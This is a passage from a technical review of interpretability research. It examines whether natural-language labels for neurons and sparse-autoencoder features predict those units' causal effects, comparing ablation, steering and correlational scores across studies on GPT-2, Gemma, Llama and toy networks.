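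In the correlation baseline, the 20% of first-layer neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still about 1,280 of the 6,400 neurons in each GPT-2 XL layer. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

### Labels, neurons or tasks

The poor results could come from the labels, the choice to label single neurons, or the tasks. The correlation baseline is the best evidence that the tasks were not the cause. It used the same prompts and the same number of neurons but found neurons with much larger effects, so the tasks could detect effects.

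Each template still tests only one use of a concept. A neuron labelled "numbers" might matter for prices but not for converting miles. Huang and colleagues used two tasks per concept partly because neurons with the same vague label may do different things. The experiment could also miss an effect because it swapped activations only at the last token, while a neuron in layer 30 might matter at the number itself.

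They regard success on even one task as strong evidence for a label, while each failure only lowers confidence in it. This is reasonable when the swap must produce one particular answer out of many, which is unlikely to happen by chance. It is less convincing for a choice between "he" and "she", where an experimenter who tries thousands of neurons on a few pairs will find some that succeed by chance.

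It is also difficult to turn a label into a prediction, because a label such as "numbers" does not specify which answer should change or how. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) removes this step by training language models to describe the result of an intervention directly. The model learns to predict what would happen if a feature were added at certain tokens, either by giving the new output or by stating that the output would stay the same.

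The comparison with the correlation baseline suggests that the labels were a poor guide to which neurons to swap. This fits the finding that even the best-scoring labels had an average F1 of 0.56 on constructed sentences. But the baseline had an advantage because it used the test prompts to choose neurons. Using separate sentences to choose them would make the comparison fairer.

The experiment is also a weak test for the rarer concepts. The smallest group was 1% of the neurons, or 64 in a single layer. If labels about plural endings are spread evenly across the layers, only about six neurons per layer have one. More than 90% of the smallest group would then have labels that don't mention plurals, so it isn't surprising that the group did no better than a random one. This doesn't explain the results for verbs or locations, which have several hundred labelled neurons per layer on the same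 assumption.

The result also shows little about the best labels. Only about 1,700 neurons have simulation scores of at least 0.8, or about 35 per layer across all concepts. A group of 64 neurons for one concept would therefore usually include many whose labels scored lower on OpenAI's measure.

Single neurons may also have failed because the capital task has too many possible answers. One neuron would need a different activation for each of 30 or more countries, and later layers would have to turn each value into a different city. A single neuron is more likely to succeed on a task with two answers, such as singular or plural, so the LSTM's plural unit would be a natural candidate for a swap.

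Swapping one neuron also leaves thousands of others with their original values for 2023, and these may outweigh the swapped value. The swap could then move the model towards 2001 without making 2001 the top answer, which would count as a failure under interchange intervention accuracy.

An exploratory forum post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, compares prompts that lead Gemma 2 2B to "Austin" and "Sacramento", and looks for neurons that have different activations on the two prompts and a strong estimated effect on the answer. Transferring the activation difference for one neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4% and narrowed the gap with "Austin". A single neuron can therefore have a substantial effect that an all-or-nothing measure would miss. The result is not evidence about labels, because the neuron had none and was chosen for its estimated effect.

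### Swapping groups and directions

Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are probably not the best unit of analysis, and were more optimistic about explaining groups of neurons in a formal language such as code. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) had already introduced a way to search for a better unit, called distributed alignment search. In its simplest form, it swaps activations along one direction u, which has a length of one:

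h′ = h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · u) u

Here h_b and h_s are a layer's activations on the base and source inputs. The formula replaces the component of h_b along u with that of h_s and leaves the components orthogonal to u unchanged. If u points along a single neuron, this swaps only that neuron's activation. The search adjusts u so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer.

On both of the paper's tasks, the learned directions did at least as well as the best neurons from a brute-force search. One task depended on whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and the method reached 100% accuracy on it.

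A good swap should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, checks this with *RAVEL*'s method. The test replaces the values of some features active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". If those features encode only the city's country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often other attributes are preserved. Swapping all the features or none of them would score about 50%, because either would meet only one of these two goals.

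*MIB* compared several kinds of unit on such tasks. For each kind, it used training examples to learn which parts of the residual stream to swap.

| What the swap should change | Learned directions | Selected raw dimensions | Selected sparse-autoencoder features | Whole residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Country of a city | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
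| Carried digit in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

(Interchange intervention accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The first row uses a small multiple-choice dataset.)

Learned directions did best, and raw dimensions did better than sparse-autoencoder features. The country scores are less impressive than they look, because *MIB* also balances questions whose answers should change with questions whose answers shouldn't. Swapping the whole stream scored 47%, so the 53% for raw dimensions is only a small improvement. For the carried digit, the researchers found only faint signs of success and suggested that the models may not use such a variable.

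These results support the idea that meaningful variables often lie along directions that involve many neurons. They don't test labels, since *MIB* chose its units by training on the swaps and used no written descriptions. Its raw dimensions are entries of the residual stream, whereas OpenAI labelled MLP neurons. Still, groups of raw dimensions did better than the whole stream, so a poor result for label-selected neurons doesn't mean the network's own components are useless for this kind of test.

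### Replacing activations with predictions from the label

The replacement value can also be predicted from the label. OpenAI's GPT-2 study did this in a test called ablation scoring, which is more demanding than simulation scoring. The test replaced a neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 predicted from the label. If the label captures what matters about the neuron, GPT-2's output should hardly change.

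Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in the notation used here is

score = 1 − [average D(M(x; a ← p(x)), M(x))] / [average D(M(x; a ← μ), M(x))]

Here p(x) is the predicted activation and μ is the neuron's mean activation. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Suppose fixing a neuron at its mean gives an average divergence of 0.010, and using the predictions gives 0.002. The score is then 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that are only as good as the mean.

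The test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on the simulation score, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. According to Oikarinen and Weng, most of OpenAI's labels scored very close to zero on this test when the text consisted only of random excerpts.

Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar test on ResNet-50. An image-and-text model predicted each neuron's activation from its label. They measured the change in the classifier's loss instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They compared three existing labelling methods with two versions of their own method, which describes a neuron as a weighted list of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

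| Labelling method | Average correlation with real activations | Average substitution score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, from dataset labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, from an image-and-text model | 0.377 | 0.073 |

Even the best method removed only about 7% of the disturbance caused by fixing a neuron at its mean. A short calculation suggests why the scores are so low. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real activations and the best possible scale, their typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from using the mean. If the change in loss is proportional to the size of the error, the score should be about

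1 − √(1 − r²)

The formula gives 0.074 for r = 0.377, almost exactly the measured 0.073, and 0.044 for r = 0.292. It underestimates the values for the three weaker methods, partly because averaging r across neurons obscures the few with much better labels. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of the error, so the corresponding estimate for GPT-2 is r², or about 0.02 for layer 10's average simulation score of 0.147.

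This test provides little evidence for the necessity claim or the output claim, even though it changes the network. The formula divides by the effect of fixing the neuron at its mean, so a neuron that barely affects the output can score as high as one that the model depends on. The formula also doesn't measure how the output changes. If a neuron activates on years but promotes food words, the label "years" could still predict its activations perfectly and score 1. The test is best understood as a stricter check of the input claim, in which a wrong prediction counts more when it has a larger effect on the output.

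### Rewriting a whole layer from its labels

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, applied the same idea to thousands of labels at once. They trained a transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any token. They then generated a label for each feature and asked Llama 3 8B to predict from the label how active the feature should be. They replaced the transcoder's real activations with these predictions and ran the rest of Pythia as usual.

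With every feature replaced, Pythia predicted text about as badly as an early version that had seen only 10% to 15% of its training data. Setting the layer's output to zero had a similar effect. The transcoder caused part of the loss, since even with its real activations the model did only as well as it had after 25% of training. But a predictor that ignored the labels and always answered "inactive" would have done almost as well as one that used them.

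The main problem was false alarms. Even if predictions are right for 99% of the inactive features, over 320 features are wrongly switched on, ten times the number that should be active. Paulo and Belrose measured a rate closer to 80%, which implies about 6,500 false alarms per token. A label with that accuracy might look acceptable in a detection test, where activating and non-activating passages are equally common, but it is useless for rebuilding a layer in which nearly all features are inactive.

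When each feature's predictions were rescaled to match how often and how strongly it really activates, most of the false positives went to zero, but so did many correct predictions. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. Replacing real values with predictions did less damage for features with high detection scores than for randomly chosen ones, so the scores did identify better labels.

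The experiment tests both the labels and Llama's ability to apply them, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes with the same labels. The labels also contained some usable information. When Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the real distribution of activations, instead of to an estimate of it from other text, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero.

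## Correlational and causal results compared on the same units

Scoring labels without intervening on the units takes the least compute when there are thousands to check. Relying on these scores makes sense if a label that predicts when a unit activates also predicts what happens when someone amplifies the unit. Several studies have measured both on the same units, but their results bear on two different questions. The first is whether a unit whose activating inputs are easy to describe also has an effect on the output that is easy to describe. The second is whether a label that correctly describes a unit's inputs also correctly describes its effects.

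### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues measured how much easier it is to guess a feature's label after reading text that the model wrote while they amplified the feature. A scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a passage and then a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. It computes the probability that the label comes next. The intervention score is

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

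Suppose the label is "Asia", and its log probability is −8 after normal text and −6 after steered text. The difference of 2 means steering made the label e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

For each feature, the researchers took 40 passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first activating token. They used ten passages to write a label and the other 30 to score it. The model continued each passage for up to eight tokens, with and without the feature's direction added.

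A very strong push can make the model write the same few words after any prompt, which would make almost any feature easy to label. They therefore adjusted the push for each feature until it changed the next-token probabilities by a set amount, measured by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the normal probability of token t, q(t) is its probability with the push, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the push changes nothing.

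In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features had higher intervention scores than random directions, and labels scored higher on their own features than on others. Across features, intervention scores had a slightly negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure how well a judge can use a label to recognise the tokens that activate its feature. There was little correlation in early layers, where all the intervention scores were low, or in the last layer, where the reason is less clear.

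The two scores belonged to different labels. The fuzzing labels came from text that activates the feature, and the intervention labels came from the tokens whose probabilities rose most when the researchers added the feature's direction. Features whose inputs were harder to describe had effects that were, on average, slightly easier to describe, but this doesn't show that a label with a high fuzzing score is worse at predicting effects. Arad and colleagues cite the result as a weak negative correlation between natural-language explanations and features' causal role, which is more than this design can support.

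### Responding to a word and producing it

Arad and colleagues' own comparison uses no written labels. For each feature, they calculated from the model's output weights the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most, and used this list in two scores:

input score = share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on the list

output score = P(steered) − P(normal), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

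The rank and probability are for whichever listed token the model ranks highest as the next word after "In my experience,". Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so for any likely token the term in brackets is close to 1 and the output score is roughly the increase in that token's probability. The "primary" feature described at the start had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

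Across 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B, input and output scores were rarely high together, though the paper gives no percentage. Most features scored close to zero on at least one. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both.

The input score measures whether a feature activates on the same tokens that it promotes, so a feature can score low even if its inputs are easy to describe. A feature that activates on every year and promotes the names of months would score 0, because no year is on its list of promoted tokens. The finding is therefore that features rarely both respond to a word and make the model write it. This is less surprising than finding that their inputs are hard to describe, because a word is seldom followed by itself.

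The few features with high scores on both measures show this well. One had "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another had "long" at the top, and amplifying it produced "term". In both cases the model continued as if the listed word had just appeared. The label "contact" would correctly describe what activates the first feature but not its most visible effect.

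Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, the models wrote an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping the same number of random features made no significant difference. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens.

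AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test because it pairs each feature with a written concept. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, being fluent and following the topic of the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent text that never mentions the concept scores 0.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
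|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

(Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned.)

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement in steering over the published AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But the gain was smaller compared with their own run without selection, a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Selection also reduces the number of concepts available for steering. Even so, the result suggests that anyone choosing a feature by its written concept should first check its effect on the output.

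### Giving the same label both tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues address the question about labels more directly by giving every label an input test and an output test. A label passes the input test if five sentences written to fit it activate the unit more, on average, than five unrelated sentences. It passes the output test if a judging model can use it to pick, from three batches of text, the one generated while the unit was steered. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

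Each batch contains 12 texts of up to 25 tokens, one for each combination of three openings and four settings of the unit. Two settings raise the unit's activation and two lower it, by amounts chosen to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. One feature had the label "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". All six texts with the feature raised mentioned an epidemic or a crisis, while the six with it lowered were about films, software and other unrelated subjects. A label that correctly describes what a unit promotes may therefore fit only half of the batch, which makes the judge's task harder.

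The researchers compared three sources of labels for 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: text that activates the neuron, tokens that its output weights promote or suppress, and tokens whose logits change most when they clamp the neuron.

| Source of the neuron's label | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Activating text | 85.6% |
| Activating text, best of several candidate labels | 89.8% |
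| Tokens from the output weights | 71.2% |
| Tokens changed by clamping | 74.0% |
| All three sources | 86.2% |

The neurons' output results were much lower. A single-source method scored 39%, and a two-source method scored 41.7%. Labels made from tokens did better than those made from activating text, including the best-of-several version, the reverse of their order in the input test.

These percentages include lucky guesses. If the judge recognises the right batch for a share k of the labels and guesses for the rest, its score is

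k + (1 − k) / 3

A score of 41.7% gives k ≈ 0.13, so the label helped the judge for only about one neuron in eight. The input results also need correcting for chance, since a neuron's average activation almost always differs between two sets of sentences, and a worthless label would pass about half the time. By the same reasoning, a score of 85.6% implies that about 71% of the labels made from activating text were informative. The gap between the two tests therefore remains large after correcting for guesses.

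Sparse-autoencoder features need a separate comparison because a feature is often inactive on all ten sentences, in which case the averages tie at zero and the label fails. A worthless label would therefore almost never pass, so 56% for features can be better evidence than 71% for neurons.

| Source of the feature's label | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers | GPT-2 small, residual stream | GPT-2 small, MLP layers |
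|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Tokens from the output weights | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Tokens changed by clamping | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| One label written from all three | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| Three finished labels joined together | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

(Percentage passing the input test, then the output test. The margins of error are mostly between 2 and 3 points.)

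Labels made from tokens did far worse than labels made from activating text on the input test, and had little or no advantage on the output test. In GPT-2's residual stream, labels made from activating text did as well on the output test as those made from tokens. The token labels' advantage was clearer for residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, where the two kinds of token label scored 56.5% and 54.9%, compared with 49.2% for labels made from activating text.

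Labels written only from activating text scored well above 33% on the output test in two of the table's three columns, and in Gemma as well. Labels for GPT-2's MLP features were the exception, at 34.0%. The text that activates a feature therefore often contains useful information about its effects.

In Llama, single labels written from all three sources passed the input test 62.7% of the time. Joining three finished labels instead lowered this to 39.1% and slightly raised the output score, so some of the difference between the tests comes from how a label is written. These figures are averages for each method, so they don't show how often the same label passed one test and failed the other.

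### A hand check of 100 features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read two labels for each of 100 Gemma features, one made from activating text and one from the output weights. They considered only labels that had passed both tests.

In 41% of cases, a feature's input label and output label were similar. For example, both labels for one feature described genres of storytelling. In 23%, the labels were complementary, as with a feature labelled "political events and milestones" from its inputs and days, weeks and months from its outputs. In another 23%, the output label was a more abstract version of the input label. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. For instance, one label described notable places and organisations while the other described self-reflection and purpose.

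The labels "business competition" and "war" can both be right for the feature that activates on business competition and promotes words about war, because one describes its input and the other its output. Even so, "business competition" could fail the output test, and "war" could fail the input test if the test sentences were about battles.

Agreement among all features may be lower than 41%, because the selection removed features with a label that failed either test. Some of the remaining labels probably passed by luck. If the judge either recognises a batch or guesses, a score of 56.5% means about 35% of labels were recognisable and another 22% passed by guessing. Nearly four in ten passes would then be lucky, which could explain some of the unrelated pairs.

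### FADE's four measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assesses a label with three measures of a unit's inputs and one of its effects.

Clarity tests whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the unit. A language model writes passages from the label, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on random text:

clarity = | 2 × AUC − 1 |

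The AUC is the share of pairs in which the written passage activates the unit more than the random one. A score of 0 means the label doesn't help. Because the score is an absolute value, a label also scores 1 if its concept always lowers the unit's activation.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing text. A language model rates passages from across the unit's activation range as containing the concept, partly containing it or not containing it, and the researchers drop the partial matches. Purity is the average precision computed from the same ratings. It measures how exclusively the unit's strong activations belong to the concept, and it falls whenever passages without the concept activate the unit more strongly than passages with it.

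Faithfulness measures the effect of changing the unit. The model continues random passages with the unit at several strengths, and a language model rates whether each continuation contains the concept:

faithfulness = max(R_best − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

R_0 is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the unit is set to zero, and R_best is the highest share at any strength. If amplification raises the share from 2% to 20%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.98 ≈ 0.18.

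A label can score well on some input measures and badly on others. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". A language model given that label would tend to write about clothing, so clarity was low. Existing passages that strongly activated the feature contained the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity were high. A feature with several meanings can have the opposite result if its label names only one of them, because sentences written from the label activate the feature, but so does a lot of text unrelated to the label.

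The largest gap was between the input measures and faithfulness. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 neurons and 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with labels made from activating text. The neurons' labels averaged 0.67 for clarity, 0.74 for responsiveness and 0.61 for purity, but only 0.01 for faithfulness. The features' labels averaged 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69 on the same three input measures, and 0.16 for faithfulness.

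The researchers amplified the two kinds of unit differently, so this result doesn't show that features are 16 times as effective. They multiplied each neuron's existing activation, but set each feature to multiples of its highest observed activation. On random text, a "years" neuron might have an activation of only 0.05, and even ten times that could be far below its usual activation on a year. Setting the neurons to multiples of their highest activations would make the comparison fairer.

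Improving a feature's label usually improved the input measures without improving faithfulness, as a comparison of the models that wrote the labels shows.

| Model writing the labels | Purity | Clarity | Responsiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
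| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The smallest model, which often failed to give a properly formatted label, scored worst on every measure. From the 8B model to GPT-4o, clarity rose by 0.11 and purity by 0.07, but faithfulness stayed the same. Correlational scores can therefore help identify very bad labels, but among reasonable labels, a better score did little to predict the feature's effects.

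Labels made from the tokens that a feature promotes scored higher on faithfulness than labels made from activating text (0.29 against 0.21), but lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.57). This agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for Gemma. The size of the difference in faithfulness is uncertain, because Puri and colleagues report 0.17 for the same activating-text labels in another comparison.

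The faithfulness measure is biased in both directions. It keeps the best result from several intervention strengths and doesn't check whether the text makes sense, so a model that repeats the label's main word could score well. But a unit that suppresses its concept scores 0 even if the label describes it correctly.

### Agreement in a driving model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) reports some agreement between inputs and effects in a model that plans a car's path. The model receives an image from a front camera, the car's recent motion and its intended route. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and selects one. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 features on the model's internal state just before it proposes these paths.

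The researchers used an image editor to turn green traffic lights red in 193 scenes, add pedestrians to 145 and add stop signs to 46, leaving the car's recent motion and route unchanged. For the features that responded most to each kind of edit, they recorded the average change in activation. Separately, they amplified each of these features and measured the change in braking. If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become more active after the edit and increase braking when amplified.

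The directions matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the correlation between the two changes was 0.17. A feature's response to the edits therefore explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues call the relationship positive but moderate, and acknowledge that some features that respond to the edits don't affect braking as expected.

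Several parts of the design could have weakened the relationship. Some edits failed, including one that put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted parked cars. The researchers also amplified features in the scenes where those features were already most active. A feature for red lights may be most active when the car is already stopping, which leaves less room for extra braking. The image, including its interactions with the other inputs, accounted for only about a third of the variation in the features' activations, so most of a feature's role may concern the route or the car's speed.

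The study used kinds of edit instead of written labels, but it suggests a better way to predict effects. For a "stop sign" feature, the researchers predicted what a driver should do on seeing a stop sign, rather than expecting the feature to put one into the planned path. For a language model, the equivalent would be to predict what usually follows the labelled concept. "Lenses" would then count as a success for the "contact" feature, although a judge looking for the word "contact" would count it as a failure.

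### Four causes of disagreement

One reason input and output tests can disagree is that a unit can respond to one concept and promote another. A label made from the unit's inputs then passes input tests but fails output tests, and a label made from the tokens it promotes does the reverse. The war feature is an example. In the hand check, 36% of the features had complementary or unrelated labels, which suggests that such cases are common. An experimenter can test this explanation by writing separate labels for the inputs and the outputs and checking whether each passes its own test on new examples. A better description of the inputs won't fix the mismatch, which may be why stronger labelling models didn't raise faithfulness in Puri and colleagues' experiments.

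Results can also disagree because a label is too broad or too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests with written sentences penalise broad labels, while tests with existing activating text penalise narrow ones. Two input tests can therefore disagree about the same label even without an intervention on the network.

Extra detail can also mislead people. In Boggust and colleagues' study with 24 AI experts, one feature activated on "expected to" and similar phrases, and its label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation about future events. One participant took this as a requirement and wrote a sentence about not knowing what the phrase meant, expecting the feature to stay inactive. It activated strongly. Very short labels also caused problems, such as "musician" for a feature that responds to the names of famous musicians, which wrongly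 implied that "guitarist" would activate it. If a test failed because of the label's wording, correcting the label should improve the result without any change to the unit or the intervention.

A third possibility is that the unit responds to the concept but the model makes little use of the unit. The low faithfulness of the neuron labels in *FADE* is consistent with this, but weak amplification could produce the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues pushed every unit until it changed the output by a similar amount, measured by KL divergence. This makes such cases harder to detect, because a unit with almost no normal influence received a larger push. Their test can show what a unit does under a strong enough push, but not whether the model relies on it. To test for reliance, an experimenter could ablate the unit on text that contains the concept, or amplify it only within its normal range.

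The last cause is noise in the judgements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their output test as fairly noisy. Three graduate students did the same task on 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the language model in place of a human annotator, though the task may be hard for both. Puri and colleagues compared the ratings of GPT-4o mini, their usual rater, with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two agreed on 93% of passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, but on only 45% of those in between. Such errors matter most for concepts that are rare in the output.

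Noise also makes the correlation between two scores look weaker than the relationship between the properties they measure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between units. If fuzzing had a reliability of 0.3 and an intervention score had 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.19. These values are illustrative, but van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores changed a lot with the choice of examples. Independent errors shrink a correlation without reversing it, so they can't by themselves explain the negative relationship Paulo and colleagues reported if it is real. But that relationship was slight, and a true correlation of zero can come out slightly negative in a limited sample. Repeating both scores on the same features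 with new text would show how reliable each score is and how much of the disagreement is noise.

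## Tests on networks whose correct labels are known

If an ablation contradicts a label, either the label or the ablation could be at fault. In an ordinary network, researchers can't tell which, because they don't know the correct label. They do know it in a network they build around concepts they choose. If a test rejects a correct label there, or accepts a wrong one, the test is at fault.

Causal scores need this check as much as correlational ones do. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined two ablation-based scores from SAEBench. One uses a classifier trained on examples where two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. The experimenter ablates the features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much this reduces the classifier's bias. Chanin ran this test on artificial activations built from 16,384 known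 directions. At the standard setting of ten ablated features, a perfect autoencoder, whose features were the true directions, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features ablated, better autoencoders tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). These scores grade whole autoencoders rather than labels, but the results show that a score based on an intervention can still be misleading.

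### A network with 32 known concepts

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested individual features in a very small network. Its input x is a list of 32 numbers, one per concept. Each number is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to eight numbers and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx

x̂ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i is the direction that represents concept i. Training gave less weight to errors on later concepts, and the network kept 22 concepts and dropped the ten least important.

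Bal then trained two sparse autoencoders on h, each with 128 features. The good one keeps the four highest activations on each input. The degraded one keeps 13, although a typical input contains only about one of the 22 concepts.

To decide which feature stands for which concept, Bal compared directions. The match for concept i is the feature whose direction w_j has the highest

|cos(W_i, w_j)| = |W_i · w_j| / (length of W_i × length of w_j)

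A value of at least 0.90 counts as a successful match. The formula ignores the sign, so a feature that points in exactly the opposite direction also scores 1. This step corresponds to labelling. For example, feature 78 gets the label "concept 8" because their directions line up.

Three further measurements test the label. The first is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature is active. The second is ablation specificity, measured on inputs that contain only that concept:

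specificity = (average drop in the concept's output) / (average change in the other outputs)

A ratio of 100 means that ablating the feature changes the intended output 100 times as much as a typical other output, and a ratio near 1 means that ablation damages outputs generally. The third is the same ratio for steering, where Bal activates the feature on inputs that lack the concept and measures how much the outputs rise.

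These are the results from a re-run in which Bal fixed every source of randomness.

| | Good autoencoder | Degraded autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a successful match, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Matched features that never fired for their concept | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

(The medians also include a few matches to the ten dropped concepts.)

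Most matches were therefore good labels, but five features did not activate on any of 500 inputs containing their concept. Their cosines ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them. The difference between 2 of 22 and 3 of 18 could be due to chance.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, that up to 77% of the features passing the threshold in a degraded autoencoder never fire, but the 3 of 18 is the better estimate. The 77% comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 closest matches never fired. Only one of those 17, with a cosine of 0.92, had passed the threshold. The other 16 had already failed the correlational test, so they can't show that the test is misleading. In the earlier degraded autoencoders, an average of only 11% of concepts had a successful match, or two or three out of 22, which is too few to estimate a rate. In the re-run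 the figure was 82%, so the degraded autoencoders in the two runs also differed greatly in quality.

### Two concepts that share one direction

All five silent features have the same explanation. In the toy network, concepts 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. This saves space, and the two concepts rarely cancel out because each is present in 5% of inputs and they occur together in only 0.25%.

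Feature 78 was the closest match for both concepts. Let d be the shared direction, with a length of one, and ignore the bias terms. Concept 1 pushes h along d and concept 8 pushes it the other way:

h = (x₁ − x₈) d

The feature can't have a negative activation, so its value is

z = max(0, x₁ − x₈)

The autoencoder rebuilds h as zd, and the network's outputs for the two concepts are

x̂₁ = max(0, z)  and  x̂₈ = max(0, −z)

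Suppose that only concept 8 is present, with x₈ = 0.8. Then z is already 0, so ablating the feature changes nothing. If neither concept 1 nor concept 8 is present and the experimenter forces z to −1, the output for concept 8 rises to 1. Forcing z to +1 raises the output for concept 1 instead.

Bal measured this pattern in the trained network. For concept 8, feature 78 had an ablation specificity of exactly zero and a steering specificity of 310 with the negative sign. For concept 1, the same feature fired on every input and had an ablation specificity of 535. In the other four cases, ablation again had no effect, and steering specificity was between 143 and 261. An early version of Bal's code always pushed features in the positive direction, so it wrongly measured no steering effect on a test case with an opposite match.

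Bal concludes that the autoencoder learned one feature for each shared direction and that better training can't fix this. The matching can't establish that, because it keeps only the closest feature for each concept. Training an autoencoder to rebuild h favors a second feature pointing along −d, and the matching would miss it if its cosine were 0.999 instead of 0.9997. Repeating the match with only positive cosines would show whether concept 8 has its own feature.

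### Why necessity and output need separate tests

The toy case is an extreme example of something that applies to any unit. Suppose that, near its current value, each extra unit of activation changes the output by g. Then, approximately,

effect of ablation on input x = g × a(x)

effect of adding δ = g × δ

The effect of ablation depends on both the unit's influence, g, and its activation, a(x), while the effect of steering depends only on g. If a(x) is zero, ablation has no effect however large g is. A strong steering result therefore can't show that the network relies on the unit when the concept is present.

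A strong ablation result doesn't guarantee a steering effect either. Ablation measures g on inputs that contain the concept, while amplification usually uses inputs that don't, where g may differ. For example, the GAN's "door" units produced doors on buildings but not in the sky.

The sign of the activation also matters. By the usual definition, the label "concept 8" fails the output claim for feature 78, because raising the feature's activation produces concept 1. Concept 8 appears only at negative values, which the autoencoder never produces by itself. Someone could insert concept 8 by setting the feature to a negative value, but a monitor that waited for the feature to activate would never detect that concept.

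### From the toy network to GPT-2

Bal ran the same audit on a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and cartography. Since nobody knows the model's true directions, Bal estimated each concept's direction from the difference between the model's average activations on eight prompts about the concept and on eight other prompts. Bal used a lower threshold for a match, 0.5. Seven concepts met it, and one of the seven matched features never fired.

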